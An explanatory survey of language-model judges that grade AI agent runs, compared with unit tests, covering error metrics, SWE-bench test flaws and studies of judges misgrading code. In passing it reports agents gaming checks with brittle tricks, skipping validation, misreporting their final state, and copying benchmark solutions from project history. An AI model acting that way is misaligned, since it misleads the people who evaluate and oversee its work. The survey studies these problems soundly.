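# Language models as pass-or-fail judges of AI agents, and how they compare with unit tests

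## What a pass-or-fail judge does and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a shell, an editor or a web browser. The older way to decide whether it completed the task is to run a program after it stops. For code, this is usually a unit test, a small program that runs what the agent wrote and compares the result with an expected value. For other work, it is some other rule-based check, such as a script that checks whether a shop's database now contains the right order. The newer way is to use a second language model, the judge, which reads the record of the agent's run and answers pass or fail. That record, called the trajectory or transcript, contains the agent's reasoning, its actions and what it observed after each one.

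Judges are attractive because they need only a prompt, while people have to write tests and rules for each task. Hu and Chong (2026) note in *SWE-Critix* that real software work often comes with no ready-made measure of success. But both judges and tests can be wrong, which makes it harder than it looks to say how good either one is.

### One task, from bug to verdict

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 516 agent trajectories for testing judges, describes a small coding task. The agent was told to find and fix a bug in one file of VoteNet, a neural network that detects objects in three-dimensional scans. The file specifies how many numbers per point (channels) each layer takes in. A layer named `fp2` takes in the outputs of two earlier layers side by side, 256 channels from each, so its settings should be `[512,256,256]`. They were `[256,256,256]`, and fixing the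 bug only required changing the first number.

The agent instead added the line `end_points['sa3_inds'] = fps_inds`, which stores an extra list of indices, and left `fp2` unchanged. That code change is its patch. The trajectory is everything that led up to the patch, and it can be very long on bigger jobs. Hu and Chong cite a set of software tasks whose trajectories run from 53 to 532 turns and average millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word).

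A unit test for this bug would not have to be clever. It could build the network, feed it some points and see whether it runs. With the wrong setting, `fp2` meets 512 channels where it expects 256, and the program halts with an error. The agent's patch does nothing about that, so the test fails, and nobody needs to understand the patch to know it. (Shi and colleagues in fact took their labels for tasks of this kind from checking scripts that came with the tasks, then went over them by hand.)

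Larger benchmarks work the same way, with more steps. The best known, *SWE-bench* (2023), takes its tasks from real bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. The grading service applies the agent's patch and the developers' new tests to a fixed copy of the project. It then runs two groups of tests: those that failed before the developers' fix and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass. If any test fails, the run fails. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that this rule counts a partial repair the same as no valid patch.

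The judge works by reading. For tasks like the VoteNet one, the plain judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* has four parts:

- the task description;
- the agent's trajectory;
- guidelines, which tell the judge to be impartial, to use only what the task and trajectory contain, and to pass the run only if it meets every requirement with nothing missing and nothing extra (the judge may reason step by step first, but may not suggest repairs);
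- the form of the answer, which must be the word RESULT followed by PASS or FAIL.

In the last step, a program extracts the verdict from the judge's text, but sometimes there is none to extract. Hu and Chong found that 9.6% of the answers from one off-the-shelf model broke the required format. When a verdict was unreadable, Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, asked the judge once more and counted a second unreadable verdict as a fail. Worse, the recorded verdict can contradict the judge's reasoning. In another of Shi and colleagues' cases, the agent was supposed to find a certain mathematics paper and rename the file. It read 51 papers and renamed none. The judge looked for the renamed file and wrote that it did not exist, but the recorded verdict was PASS. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of its token budget or that the software picked up an earlier piece of text.

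Designs differ a good deal in what they put in front of the judge. Li's judges of coding work see the project's name, the issue and the patch, with no trajectory. At the other end, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) supplies the task prompt, the trajectory, the submitted code, a reference solution and the benchmark's own results, and tells its judges to keep tests that the agent planned apart from tests that it ran. (Those judges sort runs into categories of behaviour instead of passing or failing them, but the warning applies to both jobs.)

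Unlike most judges, the one in the VoteNet case could open the files itself. It read the entire file, hundreds of lines long, and traced the data through three successive layers. It focused mostly on how the indices fit together, the subject of the agent's edit, and never checked the dimensions of `fp2`. Shi and colleagues list the case among their judges' failures. Since the run had failed, the judge's mistake must have been to pass it. They attribute the mistake to missing domain knowledge and to distraction by the agent's edit.

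### What to compare a verdict with

Researchers count a judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts they treat as true. These labels come from unit tests, other rule-based checks or human experts.

Once unit tests exist, they are the easiest source of labels to use, and they allow very large comparisons. Hu and Chong, for example, scored their judges on more than 43,000 runs. But agreement with the tests measures a judge's reliability only to the extent that the tests are correct. If the tests mislabel 10 runs out of 100, a judge that labels all 100 correctly will seem to have made 10 errors, while one that makes the same mistakes as the tests will score 100%.

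Tests can fail a correct solution over something as ordinary as a function's name. *SWE-Factory* (2025) gives an example from attrs, a Python library. The developers' fix added a function named `to_bool`, and the accompanying test imports it by that name. *SWE-bench* in principle allows solutions that differ from the developers' own, but here an agent that wrote a sound function under another name would fail before any test ran it. Li accordingly describes test outcomes as "reference standards, not ground truth", which seems right.

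Other rule-based checks share the weakness. WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on imitation websites, pairs each instruction with a handwritten test case, such as a comparison of one page element with a reference. The usual score for agents on Android phones compares each action with a human demonstration. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed a sample of those demonstrations in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* and found that about 36% had failed at the task.

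Sometimes the checking script and the judge apply different readings of an instruction. One task in *AJ-Bench* tells the agent to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a folder. The agent moved only one file from each pair, but the script requires both to be moved. The judge found all seven pairs, weighed both readings and accepted the agent's as "defensible", so its verdict counts as an error. The wording favours the script's reading, though many people tidying a disk would have done what the agent did.

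Human experts can handle cases like that, but they are slow and expensive. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six specialists in web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning from each run. They judged whether the agent had reached its goal, whether it had done anything unnecessary that could have side effects, and whether it had got stuck in a loop. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time, so we should not expect a judge measured against one expert to do much better than that.

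### Counting the errors

A judge can make a false pass, which means accepting a failed run, or a false fail, which means rejecting a successful one. As an example, three hypothetical judges each grade the same 100 runs, of which 60 truly succeeded and 40 failed.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good runs passed | 54 | 42 | 60 |
| Good runs failed (false fails) | 6 | 18 | 0 |
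| Bad runs passed (false passes) | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| Bad runs failed | 24 | 36 | 0 |
| Agreement (accuracy) | 78% | 78% | 60% |
| Precision | 54/70 = 77% | 42/46 = 91% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Recall | 54/60 = 90% | 42/60 = 70% | 60/60 = 100% |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0 |

Accuracy is the share of all runs on which the judge's verdict matches the reference label. The lenient judge and the strict one have the same accuracy, although the lenient judge passes 40% of the bad runs and the strict one passes 10%.

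Precision and recall measure false passes and false fails separately. Precision is the share of passed runs that truly succeeded, and recall is the share of truly successful runs that passed. Which matters more depends on the use. Lù and colleagues rank judges by precision because if developers train a new agent on the runs a judge accepted, every false pass becomes a bad example. Pan and colleagues used verdicts to decide when an agent should try again. For them, false fails did more harm, because the agent had to redo a task it had already got right, and the second attempt nearly always failed.

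F1 rolls precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The lenient judge's F1 is 2 × 0.77 × 0.90 / (0.77 + 0.90), or 0.83. A judge that passes everything can still get a high F1, because the formula leaves out the number of bad runs correctly failed. In the last column of the table, such a judge gets 0.75, only 0.04 below the strict judge. This weakness grows as agents improve. If 90 of the 100 runs had succeeded, passing everything would give an F1 of 0.95.

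F1 can hide a judge's failure to catch bad runs. Hu and Chong tested an off-the-shelf reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as a judge on 43,445 coding runs, of which 14,704 had failed their tests. The model scored an F1 of 0.75 but rejected only 51 of the failed runs. Accepting every run unread would have given a higher F1, about 0.80, and an accuracy of 66%, compared with the model's 57%. After training for the task, the same model rejected 9,426 of the failed runs, almost two thirds, yet its F1 rose only to 0.84. Anyone who reports a judge's F1 should also report the share of bad runs it accepts.

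Cohen's kappa deals with the problem by subtracting the agreement that luck alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The lenient judge passes 70% of runs, and 60% of runs are labeled as passes. If the judge passed runs at random, it would agree with the label on a pass in 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of cases and on a fail in 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%, for a total of 54% agreement by chance. Its actual agreement is 78%, so its kappa is (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that passes everything gets 0. The strict judge has a slightly higher kappa than the lenient one, although its F1 is lower. For comparison, Li computes a kappa of 0.78 for the two experts who agreed 89.3% of the time.

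### The early results

Model judges were first used to evaluate chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 a question and two answers and asked which was better. They asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to make the same kind of comparison, using 80 two-part questions and answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With ties included, the figures for the first part of each question were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% by chance.

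The result led to a great deal of model-based grading, but it is weak evidence that a model can tell whether a patch fixes a bug. The model matched the majority's preferences between chat replies. Two readers can prefer different replies without either being wrong, whereas a patch either fixes the bug or doesn't.

Pan and colleagues applied the idea to agents the next year and asked for a verdict of success or failure. Their judge received the user's instruction, the list of actions, the agent's reply and the final screen. In the version that was most accurate on WebArena, a smaller model described the screenshot in words and GPT-4 judged from that description. Its verdicts matched the handwritten checks 82.1% of the time. GPT-4V, which saw the screenshot directly, matched them 80.6% of the time, and Lù and colleagues later quote this figure as the best.

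The agent under test succeeded on only about 15% of its tasks, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed with the checks on roughly 85% of them, more than any judge in the experiment did. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about a judge's skill from 80% agreement alone. The verdicts were still useful, since the agent improved by up to 29% in relative terms when they were used to decide when it should retry. But in about a tenth of the correct verdicts that Pan and colleagues examined, the judge had reached the right answer for the wrong reasons.

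### Why reading might beat testing, and why it might not

A test covers only what its author thought of. A judge can in principle recognise a correct solution that the test rejects because its author did not foresee it, as with the function under another name. An agent that buys the right product and three wrong ones may pass a check that looks only for the right one, but the transcript shows the extra purchases. *AgentLens* (2026), a scheme for reviewing the full trajectories of coding agents, points out that an agent can satisfy a check through a brittle trick, skip validation it was supposed to do, or misreport the final state of its work, and that all of this is visible to whoever reads the run. A reader can also notice that working code is messy and hard to maintain, which few tests try to check.

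Most judges do not run anything, so they have to infer what a program would do, while a test can run it and find out. *OpenComputer* (2026), which compares the two methods on agents that operate desktop software, describes how a judge sees a narrow window of the terminal and infers the rest, while a checking program inspects the state in which the agent left the machine.

The judge also gets much of its evidence from the agent it is judging. A transcript contains the agent's justifications for its work, and these can sway a language model. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve an elementary mathematics problem when asked separately, yet accept a wrong answer to the same problem when shown one. In a small trial with ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 misgraded 14 of 20 cases. The errors fell to 3 when it first wrote its own solution and then received that solution as a reference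 for grading.

It is less clear how much of this applies to agents. Li tested one version of the worry directly by randomly varying whether judges of coding patches saw the agent's closing message. The message did not measurably raise the number of false passes. In the VoteNet case, too, Shi and colleagues blame the agent's edit, which a judge has to read whatever else it is shown.

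## How often unit tests themselves are wrong: the SWE-bench record

When we score a judge against unit tests, we assume the tests are correct. Researchers have checked this assumption most thoroughly for SWE-bench and its successors, and have found many tests that pass broken patches and many that fail working ones.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each SWE-bench task starts from a resolved bug report in one of 12 Python projects. Developers fixed the bug with a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers merged into the main code. The pull request changed the tests as well as the code. The benchmark holds back those tests and gives the agent only the bug report and the code from before the fix.

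The grader then runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests should show whether the agent fixed the bug, and pass-to-pass tests should show whether it broke something else.

The check for new breakage covers only the test files that the pull request changed, as Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, so a patch can break something that the project tests elsewhere and still pass. The grader can also record results incorrectly, because it extracts them from a text log by pattern matching. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that it made errors when a test's entry ran over two lines, and that in one task it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test.

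Most of the studies below use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says that software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, three engineers to a task, and removed those with overly specific tests, vague descriptions or unreliable set-ups. These faults all cause false fails. The review did much less to address tests that are too weak.

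### Patches that pass but are wrong

Wang and colleagues re-examined the 877 patches from three agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Their simplest check was to run all of each project's test files instead of just the changed ones. Of the patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' own fix passed. That figure is hard to dispute because the tests were the developers' own and the researchers had excluded unstable tests and tests that only checked coding conventions.

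To find subtler differences, they then had a small model, GPT-4o mini, write new tests that would pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers', or the reverse. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix is not always wrong, because a bug report often allows more than one behaviour, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not settle the other 51. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates an agent's score by roughly six percentage points. The true share could be a good deal higher, because two thirds of the sample remained unsettled.

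One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 crashed the program with a message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. A faulty safety check caused the crash by treating every number as having an imaginary part. The developers repaired the check, whereas the agent's patch skips it whenever evaluation is off. The patch stops the crash and passes SWE-bench's tests, but it also lets the library accept points that do have imaginary coordinates.

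*UTBoost* used GPT-4o to write extra tests and ran them on both the developers' patches and the agents'. Where the results differed, two authors examined the case themselves. They found inadequate tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Inadequate tests and errors in reading logs had together led the grader to wrongly pass 169 patches in Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a separate selection of 300 tasks. Some of the differences between leading agents disappeared after the correction. Amazon's agent had led the Verified ranking with 55.0% to its nearest rival's 54.2%, and both fell to 53.6%.

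*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same lead author, strengthened the tests more aggressively. A model first wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote patches that were subtly wrong but still passed, and tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

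The 2,184 patches are all wrong only if the new tests are fair, and one of the paper's own examples leaves room for doubt. The task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The developers' patch converts the password to text first, while 25 of the agents' patches don't. The original test didn't reveal the difference because it used only a text password. Yu and colleagues added a test with passwords of other types, such as whole numbers, and those 25 patches fail it. But the request, as they summarise it, was only to reorganise the code and didn't mention such passwords, so a maintainer might well have accepted the patches. The method does include a step to loosen tests that are tied too closely to the developers' solution, and three models vote on whether a variant patch is equivalent to that solution, so some of the 19.8% depends on language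 models' judgement.

Probably between 8% and 20% of the passing patches in these studies were wrong. The low estimate is based on the developers' own tests, and the high estimate on model-written tests.

### What maintainers would merge

The people who maintain a project may also reject a patch that works. In March 2026, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared SWE-bench's grades with maintainers' decisions. They recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch and, if not, why. The researchers did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

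Maintainers disagree with one another, and with their own past decisions, so the researchers mixed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged in with the models' patches. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human-written patches. The researchers then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' scores from maintainers were 34.9 points lower than their scores from the tests before this adjustment, and 24.2 points lower after it. Even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

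The adjustment is rough. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-50s to about 80%, and METR's error bars don't include that uncertainty. The gap also varied a lot between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had a single reviewer, so part of the difference may reflect that person's standards.

Maintainers could reject a patch because it did not properly fix the bug, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for example too wordy or out of line with the project's conventions. If the task was to fix a bug, only the first two reasons mean that the tests wrongly passed the patch. METR charts the split without giving overall percentages, but The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes the researchers as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of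 the rejections to basic functional errors. The mix also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor but also drew more complaints that the bug was still there, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's improvement was mostly in code quality.

METR's result therefore doesn't show that half of all passes are false. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. When the researchers counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so the maintainers' objections weren't only about final details.

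METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. It therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and could have recognised some of the old human patches. They also ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but this disappeared when it kept only the models that had been the best of their time. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

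An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, counted functional faults separately from problems such as poor documentation. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers, who were not maintainers of the projects, reviewed 15 of the submissions, four of which had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. Of those four, one had a fault in its core function, three had poor documentation, and all four included too few tests of their own. The researchers estimated that such patches needed another 26 minutes of human work on average. Four patches are far too few to estimate a rate, but they fit the larger study's finding that most of the problems that kept passing patches from being merged were ones the tests were not designed to detect.

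### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's audit of February 2026 covered the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that o3, one of the company's reasoning models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely hard or impossible for anyone to pass.

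In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow: they required specific details of the developers' solution. The tests for one task import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, much like the `to_bool` example from attrs. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide: they checked for things the description didn't ask for. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three separate bugs in a SymPy function. The description covers only one of them, so agents often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

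A test that unfairly fails correct work can still pass an agent that remembers the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them requires an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django added this parameter around version 4.1.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI looked for tests that might reject a correct patch. Because reviewers can be too quick to call a test unfair, an agent then had to write an alternative fix, run the tests on it and see them reject it. The audit found such a fix for 1,091 tasks, or 48%, and both companies' models upheld the verdict for 963 of them. Models still had to decide whether the alternative fix was correct,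 but sceptics can inspect the patch themselves.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's advice in February was to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the advice in July, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each of those, running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This route led to 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%, and it sorts the faults into four kinds:

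- tests that insist on details the instructions never specified;
- instructions that leave out something the tests require and that nobody could reasonably infer;
- tests that check too little, so that incomplete work passes;
- instructions that mislead, or contradict the tests.

Three of these lead to false fails. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a case where the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. The third kind leads to false passes. It was the most common fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents' route, and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

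Models can pass some of the tasks that OpenAI calls broken. The best models were scoring 80.3% on these 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, passing every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so the broken tasks those models passed must make up at least a tenth of the whole set. Weak tests would explain some of those passes, and cheating would explain some of the others. The Decoder reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models were copying the solution from the project's history.

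The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had already reported problems the day after OpenAI's February announcement. It described an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude, which found that weak tests were among the most common faults, a different emphasis from OpenAI's. In one task, the developers of a program called flipt had written an "is not one of" operator that did exactly the same as "is one of". Their tests at the time passed despite the mistake, and the benchmark copied them. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but an agent passes the test only if its operator returns false.

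In May 2026 the company Datacurve tried to measure how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests misgrade model runs. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random and ran ten model configurations three times on each. The tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24%. On 30 tasks from DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%.

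A language model produced the reference labels in that comparison by reading each patch and deciding whether it solved the problem. Datacurve therefore measured how often the tests disagreed with a judge, and counted every disagreement as an error by the tests. Datacurve also has an interest in the outcome, because it was comparing a rival's benchmark with its own. The 24% figure is believable, since OpenAI's engineers found many unfair tests by other means. But these numbers are not evidence that judges are more accurate than tests, because Datacurve's method assumes that the judge is right.

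*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), released in October, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. Its two audits had flagged only 200. Some repairs addressed problems other than unfair tests, such as instructions that revealed the developers' solution. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a separate clean-up in which the maintainers of another version revised 102 tasks that users had reported, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

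### Why the estimates of false fails differ so much

METR reported far fewer false fails than OpenAI. Its main analysis assumed that there were none, meaning that maintainers would also reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. Maintainers would have accepted a failed patch for only one of the 27 tasks (3.7%), while OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

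Most of the difference comes from how each group chose its tasks. OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one of the main reasons for such failures. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks. Even if the other 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were all sound, that would be 16% of the whole set, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated earlier.

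METR's sample is small and was not chosen at random. Its 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. The maintainers also applied a stricter standard than whether the patch worked. They turned down a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged, so they presumably turned down some working patches among the 31 too, and each of those rejections would have made the tests' decision look correct.

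A faulty task does not always lead to a misgraded run. OpenAI and the SWE-Gym audit count tasks on which a correct patch could fail, but an agent may never write such a patch. It may happen to choose the same function name as the developers and so pass the test, or it may get the bug wrong, in which case the failing grade is correct. Datacurve counted runs instead of tasks, which is closer to what someone scoring a judge needs to know.

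False fails make up a growing share of failures as agents improve, because the real failures disappear first. When OpenAI published its February audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failed tasks. An agent with that score that passed 31 of the 82 faulty tasks, as GPT-5.2 apparently did, would fail the other 51, which is more than half of its failures.

With errors on this scale, even a perfect judge would look mediocre when scored against the tests. If the tests pass an agent on 80 of 100 tasks, but are wrong about 8 of those passes and 10 of the 20 failures, a perfect judge would agree with them on only 82 tasks. These numbers are hypothetical, but plausible for a strong agent on SWE-bench Verified, given the audits.

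### Where tests do better

Much of the trouble arises because developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees, and had no reason to allow for other solutions. Checks written specially for agents tend to be too lenient instead. *Veritas* (2026), which audits the official graders of several other agent benchmarks, lists 158 confirmed faults, of which 91 made a grader too lenient and 29 too strict. One grader for lists of genes ignored any wrong genes, so adding them did not lower an agent's score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work in a command line, the auditors got a defective result past the tests for only 6 of 66 tasks.

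Some benchmarks have tests that rarely pass a wrong patch. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) gives models short programs with planted bugs and measures whether they repair the bugs without rewriting everything else. To check the tests, the researchers took 216 passing patches that differed from the original program and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming-practice site with a fuller set of hidden tests. LeetCode rejected 4 (1.85%). In another check, experienced Python programmers read 100 passing patches and found no errors.

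These are small, self-contained problems, many from programming contests, whose organisers write tests to catch wrong answers. A wrong program is also less likely to pass when the model is repairing code than when it is writing from scratch, since most of the code is already correct and the tests only have to catch what the model changed. The researchers cite a false-pass rate of 6.5% for one of their source benchmarks when models write the whole program. In their own study, the four patches that LeetCode rejected contained more unnecessary rewriting on average than those it accepted, which also suggests that smaller changes are safer.

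## Telling correct code from incorrect code by reading it

Short programs with thorough tests are good for checking whether a judge can tell working code from broken code, because the tests are seldom wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) used more than 700 short Python tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs collections. Each task had a correct solution and a version with a known bug, so half of the programs were correct. The judges read the written requirement and one program, and could not run anything.

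### Correct programs that judges reject

Jin and Chen tried five models with three prompts. In the shortest prompt, they asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. In the middle one, they also asked for a brief explanation. In the longest, they asked for the verdict and then, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected in the two larger collections.

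| Judge | HumanEval: verdict only | with explanation | with explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict only | with explanation | with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% | 36% | 74% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% | 59% | 56% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% | 75% | 92% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 61% | 48% | 74% |

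Even with the shortest prompt, the judges rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. They passed buggy programs far less often in HumanEval and MBPP, where GPT-4o passed 2.4% and 3.7% of them, respectively. In QuixBugs, though, Mistral's model passed 40% of the buggy programs.

The longest prompt produced more false fails than the shortest for every model on every collection. GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, its false fails rose from 184 to 451, while its false passes fell from 19 to none. As a result, its accuracy fell from about 80% to 56%, on a set where guessing would score 50%. Asking for an explanation without a fix had mixed effects, and it led Mistral's model to reject fewer correct programs.

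Jin and Chen think that asking for an explanation and a repair makes a model more inclined to find fault, so it invents plausible defects. The reasons the models gave fit this account. In 48% of the 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, the models claimed a logic error, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In another 14% they added a requirement that the task did not contain, in 13% they claimed a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where "at most" was needed), and in 12% they misread the task. They rarely complained about style or speed. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 61 cases, and in 93% of these it rejected a program that its own explanation described as correct.

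These prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the experiment does not show that careful reasoning makes judges worse. The instruction to supply a fix probably implied that the code needed fixing.

Two of the five models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were well out of date by 2026. Jin and Chen also acknowledge that a requirement can allow more than one behaviour, so some of the rejections may have been based on reasonable readings of a vague task. When a judge rightly rejected a buggy program, its explanation nearly always described the symptom, but it named the right kind of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the collection.

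Jin and Chen reduced false fails by running the code. Whenever a judge rejected a program and offered a fix, their system ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing or made things worse, the system overturned the rejection. Averaged over the five models, false fails on MBPP fell from 69% to 29%, with only a small rise in false passes. But programs counted as correct if they passed the benchmark's tests, so the system had access to something close to the correct verdicts.

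### Predicting test results without running the tests

Real patches are harder to judge because their effects depend on code elsewhere in the project. One way to help the judge is to show it the hidden tests and ask whether the patch would pass them. In *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3 Opus on SWE-bench Lite. The judge read the agent's patch and the full functions it changed, then predicted the result of each new test separately. If the judge expected every test to pass, the system predicted that the patch would succeed.

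According to their abstract, this predicts the build status, meaning whether the patched project passes the new tests, in 84.8% of instances. In the results, however, 84.8% is the accuracy on individual tests, and about 85% of those tests passed. A judge that always answered "pass" would have done just as well. The real judge came close to that, recognising only about a tenth of the failing tests. Its accuracy on whole patches was 71.4%. The published precision and recall imply that about 69% of the patches in that comparison counted as successes, so a judge that passed everything would have scored only about two points lower.

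Yadavally and colleagues also gave the judge only the bug report and the patch, without the tests. Its accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 71.4% with the tests. The published figures imply that the patches had a success rate of 31%, and that the judge passed about 94% of the good patches and 91% of the bad ones. The figures for the experiment with tests imply a different success rate, although the two should match if the patches and the definition of success were the same. The difference in accuracy is therefore not a fair measure of how much the tests helped. In both experiments, the judge passed almost every patch.

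Newer models do much better when they can compare a patch with the developers' own. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) used 200 patches that an agent running Gemini 3 Pro had written for SWE-bench Verified, half of which passed the tests. The judge had to decide whether the agent's patch and the developers' patch would get the same test results. Given the bug report and both patches in a single call, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time. A simple program that measured the textual similarity of the two patches was right 73% of the time, with its cut-off chosen to suit these same patches.

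Letting the judge explore the project and read the tests, but not run them, made little difference by itself (87% accuracy). Accuracy rose to 93% when the judge also had to fill in a template, writing down what each patch changes, tracing each test through the code under both patches, and only then drawing a conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 84.5% to 91.5% with the same template.

A Django bug about two-digit years shows why the template helps. One patch calls `format(self.data.year, "04d")` and keeps the last two characters. Without the template, the judge assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function and concluded that the patch behaved the same as another patch. When the template made it trace the call, it searched the file and found that Django defines its own `format` there, which expects a date instead of a number, so the patch would crash. On a harder set of 170 pairs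 of patches, the template raised accuracy from 78% to 89%, though the judge took nearly three times as many steps. Most of its remaining errors came from not tracing the code all the way, guessing what an outside library does, or noticing a difference and dismissing it.

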